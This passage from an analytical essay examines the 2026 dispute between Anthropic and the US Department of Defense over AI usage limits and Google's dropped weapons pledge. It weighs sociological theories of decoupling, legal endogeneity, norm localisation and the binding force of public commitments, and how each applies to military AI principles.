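Hegseth told Anthropic that DoD had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. In January he had announced that DoD networks, including classified ones, would offer Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced an agreement with DoD at about the time of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked message to his staff, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that agreement as "safety theater". Anthropic competes with OpenAI and had just lost DoD as a customer, so his remark is weak evidence of how well OpenAI's terms work.

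Google's 2026 "any lawful purpose" agreement with DoD mentions almost the same two subjects on which Anthropic refused to give way. Anthropic's policy prohibited these uses, but Google's agreement says only that its models "should not be used" for them, and legal experts doubt a court would enforce that wording. A reader who compared only the subjects could easily think the companies had taken the same position.

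In February 2025, eleven months before Hegseth's memorandum, Google deleted its pledge on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, justified the change in a blog post by arguing that democracies should lead in developing AI and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together. The revised principles promise human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law. Google could make this change alone, whereas DoD needed Anthropic's consent to remove the limits in their contract, though it could stop buying from the company.

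A supplier's usage policy constrains an army only while the army needs that supplier or the supplier's competitors insist on similar limits. Neither condition held firmly in February 2026. DoD valued Claude enough to threaten compulsion, but it could turn to other companies. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures against it could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year, and other suppliers will have noticed. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the appeals court's ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in court, but even contractors who disagree with its view of the case may hesitate to ask for a usage limit.

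Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes the dispute as an apparent return to the tensions over Project Maven. Google left that project in 2018 under pressure from its own employees. In the 2026 dispute, Anthropic's leadership set the limits, and the customer tried to punish the company for keeping them. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, in their personal capacities, while their employers continued to supply DoD.

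## Why organisations adopt principles without changing, and when principles bind

In 2025 Google deleted its pledge on weapons, and in January 2026 Hegseth changed the meaning of Responsible AI in one paragraph. Sociologists and political scientists have offered more precise explanations for such changes than insincerity, mostly from studies of schools, employers and governments. They disagree about whether a commitment adopted for show can later change what an organisation's staff do.

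### Principles as ceremony

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that many of an organisation's policies and departments exist mainly because other people expect them, rather than because they help it do its work. An organisation with the expected structures looks modern and responsible, which brings it money, support and a better chance of survival, whether or not the structures work well. In one of their examples, a large defence contractor may receive payment for following agreed procedures even if its product is ineffective.

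The expected structures often get in the way of the work or conflict with one another. Meyer and Rowan thought that organisations usually cope by decoupling, which means keeping a lasting gap between their formal commitments and their daily work. The policy stays in place while staff do whatever the situation seems to require. Because exposing the gap would be embarrassing, managers state goals vaguely, collect little information about results and inspect as little as possible. Outsiders such as government agencies and boards of trustees often cooperate, since accepting a certificate is easier than checking the work it certifies.

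The two sociologists do not accuse organisations that decouple of fraud. In their view, staff who believe in an organisation's public commitments often work hard to keep things running. They take no position on whether decoupling does more harm than good, and they illustrate their theory but leave testing it to later research.

Some of what defence ministries have done fits the theory well. DoD adopted principles partly to win over engineers and universities, then left most of the posts for applying them empty. The UK Ministry of Defence told teams to treat its rulebook as an "aiming point or ideal end state". This amounts to promising reform, which Meyer and Rowan list as one way organisations live with a gap between their rules and their practice. They added that such a promise concedes that present arrangements fall short.

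They expected less decoupling where outsiders can judge what an organisation produces. Customers and governments can inspect a car, but it is hard to prove that a school taught a pupil nothing. This reasoning implies that DoD will take its "reliable" principle more seriously than its "equitable" one. A ship's captain soon notices if software fails to detect incoming missiles, but few people would learn that a system mistakes members of one ethnic group for combatants more often than others.

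Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, looked for decoupling in technology companies. They contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, most of whom worked or had worked on Responsible AI. Colleagues were friendly to these staff and said they wanted to help, but product launches took priority, companies rewarded measurable results, and constant reorganisation broke up the working relationships that ethics staff relied on. People who objected to a product often did so at some risk to their careers. Many of those who declined an interview cited confidentiality agreements, so the study cannot show how common these experiences are.

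In the simplest kind of decoupling, staff ignore a policy. Ali and colleagues thought AI ethics was also open to a less obvious kind, in which staff carry out the policy faithfully but it achieves little. They drew on the sociologists Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, who argue that this is more common where results are hard to measure and where ignoring a policy would cause a scandal. For example, a DoD team could complete every data card and model card without making its software any safer, and an auditor who looked only for ignored policies would not notice the problem.

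A policy's effect also depends on the people who apply it to particular cases. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of AI ethics staff in industry, draws on research about "street-level" officials, who in practice decide what a policy means. The Detroit detectives did this when they counted a line-up built around a face match as further evidence against Robert Williams.

### How organisations come to define compliance

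Decoupling concerns only whether staff follow a rule. Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, argued that organisations can also change what the rule means. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbade employers to discriminate but did not explain in detail how to comply. Employers adopted written policies, grievance procedures and formal evaluations on the advice of personnel specialists and lawyers. Once most large employers had them, judges began to see them as signs of fair treatment. Organisations had thus helped to define the law that was supposed to regulate them, a process Edelman called legal endogeneity.

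*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) traced this process in federal court opinions on employment discrimination. Krieger, Best and Edelman then found, in a representative sample of opinions from the first 35 years after the Act, that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on the existence of such structures without examining whether they worked. The pattern was especially strong in opinions by liberal judges, so sympathy for employers is unlikely to explain it.

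The study shows an association, and the causation could partly be reversed, since a judge who already thinks the employer should win has a reason to mention its grievance procedure. But the argument does not require judges to be biased, because they cannot observe a manager's motives, whereas an employer can easily produce a written policy in court.

Security institutions can easily shape the meaning of their rules in this way, because words such as "appropriate" leave them to work out what compliance looks like. CDAO already advertises completed Toolkit records as a quick way to show "due diligence". If investigators came to accept a completed form as proof that a team had been careful, the principle would in practice require only a completed form. Courts do not always accept this. In *Bridges*, the British judges ruled that an officer's check of each face match could not replace testing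 the software for bias.

### What happens to a norm when it travels

Political scientists who study norms (shared standards of proper behaviour) have found that institutions often change an imported norm before they accept it. Acharya, in *How Ideas Spread* (2004), called this localisation. He took the idea from historians of Southeast Asia, who had shown that the region's rulers chose Indian religious and political ideas that strengthened their own authority and adjusted them to fit existing beliefs. Local people graft an outside norm by linking it to one they already hold, and prune it by leaving out the parts that do not fit.

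Acharya compared two proposals that reached the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in the 1990s. One was an idea from Cold War Europe that states should seek security together instead of against one another. ASEAN accepted a version of it, started formal security talks among its members and took the central role in a new security institution for the wider region. The other would have let members involve themselves in one another's internal problems. It clashed with ASEAN's firm norm of non-interference and produced only some weak policy instruments.

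According to Acharya, localisation is more likely under several conditions:

- The new norm can strengthen the authority of existing institutions.
- Existing norms are strong.
- Respected insiders argue for the new norm.
- The group sees itself as unique.
- The norm can be pruned without losing its core.

DoD met most of these conditions in 2019. The Defense Innovation Board consisted of outsiders, but it had official standing and consulted generals. It tied the new principles to the law of war and presented DoD as different from any company. It also narrowed transparency to record-keeping, leaving out openness to the public.

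Reducing transparency to traceability preserves its core if the norm is meant to let somebody find out why a system failed, but not if it is meant to let people challenge a system that harms them.

For *Human Rights and Gender Violence* (2006), the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry followed activists who had to explain international ideas about violence against women in terms that people in places such as India, Fiji and Hong Kong already accepted. She argued that an idea that fits local assumptions too closely is easily accepted but challenges little, while one that keeps its full force may persuade nobody. The officers and lawyers who explain AI principles to soldiers face the same dilemma. "Fairness" would have been harder for DoD to accept than "equitable", but it might also have led to more awkward questions.

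Zimmermann, who studied children's rights, access to public information and a campaign against impunity in Guatemala, argues that the precision of a global norm determines how much room there is to translate it locally. On that view, those who drafted the general AI principles are partly responsible for what armies did with them, because they wrote "appropriate to the context" and left readers to decide what the context was.

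Unlike decoupling, localisation changes what staff do, though the change is narrower than the original norm was meant to produce. For example, a ministry that keeps excellent records for its own auditors has localised transparency, whereas publishing a principle about records without keeping any would be decoupling.

### The case against AI principles

The common AI principles closely resemble those of medical ethics, such as respecting people's autonomy and avoiding harm, which medicine has applied with some success. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that this success depended on things that AI development lacks. Doctors and patients share an aim, the patient's health, and the law obliges doctors to serve it. The profession has a long history, and it rewrote its rules after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left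 Black men with syphilis untreated. It has ethics committees, licensing boards and other ways to apply principles to cases, and it can punish those who break the rules. AI developers come from many disciplines, may never see the people their systems affect, and share responsibility with so many colleagues that faults are hard to trace to anyone.

Mittelstadt adds that agreement on a principle does not extend to the rules people derive from it. Everyone may agree that face recognition should be fair, but that is no reason to prefer a threshold of 0.6 to one of 0.7, so whoever chooses the threshold has to justify it separately.

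His argument mainly concerns private companies, and he notes that a commitment to public service may be implicit in public institutions. Armed forces and police have some of what medicine has:

| What supports principles in medicine | Armed forces | Police |
|---|---|---|
| A shared aim with the people affected | No, when the person is an enemy; the law protects civilians, but they are not the force's clients | Partly; police serve the public, but a suspect's interests often conflict with theirs |
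| A long professional history | Yes, including the law of war | Yes, including rules on evidence |
| Proven methods of applying principles | For weapons, testing and legal review; for AI principles, little that anyone has evaluated | For evidence, yes; for AI, little |
| Accountability | Military justice, often behind secrecy | Courts, complaints and lawsuits |

The objection is therefore weaker for officers than for the engineers who supply them, because a military lawyer belongs to a profession with norms and sanctions, while the contractor who trained the model probably does not. Armed forces fall furthest short on shared aims, which Mittelstadt treats as basic to trust. Unlike a doctor, whose duty is to the patient, a targeting officer has a duty to their own side.

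Munn (2022) goes further in *The uselessness of AI ethics*. He argues that AI principles are meaningless, because terms such as fairness have many conflicting definitions; isolated, because the universities that train engineers and the industry that employs them largely ignore ethics; and toothless, because breaking them has no consequences. For example, the outside council that Google announced in 2019 to review its AI projects would have had no power to veto any of them. Munn also argues that principles do harm by using up money and attention and by giving companies an argument against regulation. He would put more effort into questions of power and oppression, and into accuracy and auditing.

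There are good replies to parts of this. A vague principle can be useful when no single rule suits every case. For example, if a property is more common in one group than another, and no test can predict it perfectly, certain sensible measures of fairness cannot all hold at once. A principle can then require developers to choose a measure and disclose it, which gives critics something definite to dispute. Principles without enforcement are toothless, but a law or a contract can add it, as Directive 3000.09 did to some extent for weapons. Auditing, which Munn proposes as an alternative, needs a standard to audit against.

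His claim about harm is harder to answer. DoD's principles may have reassured people who would otherwise have pressed for a law, but nobody can know whether Congress would have passed one without the principles.

### Does reading a code change decisions?

Much of the argument about principles concerns institutions, but one experiment tested whether the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, affects individuals. The ACM describes the code as a basis for ethical decisions. For *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience.

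Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on the ACM code of ethics, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. They told the control group only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then read 11 short situations, most of them drawn from dilemmas that developers had described online, and chose one of two actions or "unsure" for each.

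The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or professionals. In one situation, developers could take company data home on a personal drive or stay late at the office. Five of the 49 professionals who had seen the code chose the drive (10%), as did six of the 56 who had not (11%). Another situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran software that recognised emissions tests and cheated on them. Among the professionals, 43% of those who had seen the code would have written such software, compared with 38% of those who had not.

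These results are weaker evidence against codes than they seem. The control group was also told that ethics mattered at the company, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general appeal. It recorded what people said they would do, without pressure from a manager or a deadline. The groups were also small, and a study of this size would often miss a real difference of 20 percentage points. In a situation about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who had seen the code picked one of the options, compared with 50% of the control group, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for running 11 tests.

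The experiment cannot support Munn's conclusion that developers did not change their established ways of working, because nobody observed their work. McNamara and colleagues report that several earlier experiments in other fields found fewer unethical choices where there was a code, while others found no significant effect.

In a side result, none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal would have written the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 would have. Students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways, so this does not prove that knowing about the scandal changed their minds. Armed forces could test inexpensively whether such knowledge matters by training one group of targeting staff on the principles and another on a detailed account of a failure such as Minab, then comparing how often each group catches an out-of-date file.

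No direct replication of the experiment appears to exist. Field studies since then have mostly asked staff about their work. In one that Munn cites, researchers interviewed people at five companies developing AI. All said ethics was important, but all answered no when asked whether their development practices took it into account. Such interviews can show a gap between what people say they value and what they do, but not whether practice would have been worse without the principles.

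### How a commitment can come to bind

The political theorist Jon Elster used the phrase "the civilizing force of hypocrisy" to describe how arguing in public can make insincere speakers behave somewhat better than they intended. People who argue in public usually have to give reasons that appeal to more than their own interests. If the reasons fit those interests too neatly, nobody believes them, so speakers accept a principle that partly goes against their interests. They cannot easily drop it later when it becomes inconvenient, because the audience remembers it.

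The political scientists Thomas Risse and Kathryn Sikkink, who edited *The Power of Human Rights* (1999) with Stephen Ropp, found a similar pattern in governments. A repressive government first denies that foreigners have any right to criticise it. Under pressure, it makes small concessions that it expects to have few consequences, such as releasing a few prisoners or signing a treaty. Opponents at home then quote its promises, and foreign governments ask about them. Officials start to argue about whether they have kept the rules, and by doing so accept that the rules apply. In some countries, though not all, the government eventually starts to follow them.

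The Soviet case shows the strength and limits of this process. In 1975 the Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act, mainly to secure recognition of Europe's post-war borders, but the text also contained promises on human rights. Within a year, dissidents in Moscow had formed a group to monitor those promises. The authorities imprisoned several members, so the promises did not protect the people who relied on them, at least at first. But the dissidents and their foreign supporters could point to a text the government had signed.

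AI principles can serve several groups in this way:

- Insiders can cite them when they ask for time to test a system. Research that McNamara and colleagues review lists a reason to refuse unethical work among the benefits of a code.
- Legislators can use them as a yardstick. When the Senate asked for a review of Responsible AI, GAO's auditors could measure DoD's projects against tenets that DoD had written itself.
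- Courts can ask whether an institution followed its own policy, though the judges in *Bridges* relied on existing law and did not need AI principles.
- Suppliers can point out that a customer's demand conflicts with its own principles. Anthropic's worry about the reliability of autonomous weapons matched one of DoD's five headings, but this did not save its contract.

This process probably achieves less in security institutions. Critics can't complain about gaps they don't know about, and secrecy hides many of them. British police chiefs' silence about biased software, for example, drew public criticism only after the Home Office published the test results. In a later book, Risse, Ropp and Sikkink also concluded that promises bind less when the leaders who make them do not control the people who must keep them. DoD's leaders can give orders, but its AI office only advises the military services,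 which have their own budgets.

An institution can also escape its principles by withdrawing them. This is difficult for a government that has signed a treaty, but it was easy for Google and Hegseth. Elster's mechanism works only if the audience that heard the promise still matters to the institution. Google's employees mattered less to the company in 2025 than in 2018, and the officials who wrote DoD's principles had left office.

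### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations can each apply to different parts of the same institution, but they lead to different expectations, and some of the differences can be observed.

| Explanation | What to expect in a security institution | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupling | New offices and documents, little inspection, projects much as before | Managers regularly inspect projects and stop some of them |
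| Organisations define compliance | Investigators accept a completed form or a human signature as proof of care | Investigators test the system whatever the paperwork shows |
| Localisation | Staff keep and fund the parts that help the mission, such as testing, and drop the parts meant for outsiders | Staff neglect the useful parts as much as the rest |
| Hypocrisy becomes costly | Conduct improves after critics expose a gap | The institution ignores the exposure, or withdraws the promise, at little cost |

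Hegseth's redefinition of Responsible AI is ambiguous evidence about whether the earlier principles constrained DoD. If they had been purely ceremonial, he would have had little reason to change them, since an ignored policy slows nobody down. His complaint about "blockers" suggests that at least some of the rules on testing and approval were having an effect. But the memorandum would also make sense if the principles were ceremonial. DoD may have stopped seeking the approval of engineers who disliked weapons work and started seeking that of voters and officials who disliked what they saw as ideological limits. Auditors could find out which explanation is right by checking whether teams tested their systems less after January 2026. If they tested as much as before, the old rules had probably mattered little, or the teams had their own reasons to test.

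Comparing the number of steps teams take to apply the principles in public and classified projects would help show why an institution adopted them. An institution concerned with its reputation can be expected to apply them best where outsiders can see the result, whereas one that believes in them should apply the useful parts equally well in classified projects, where mistakes are just as dangerous even though outsiders won't praise the effort. The public evidence leans towards the first explanation. DoD's binding instruction covers press releases, and the Marine Corps told GAO that Responsible AI tools were not available in its classified environment, though both facts may have innocent explanations. Inspectors with clearances could settle the question by comparing test records from similar public and classified projects, and could publish the result without naming any system.
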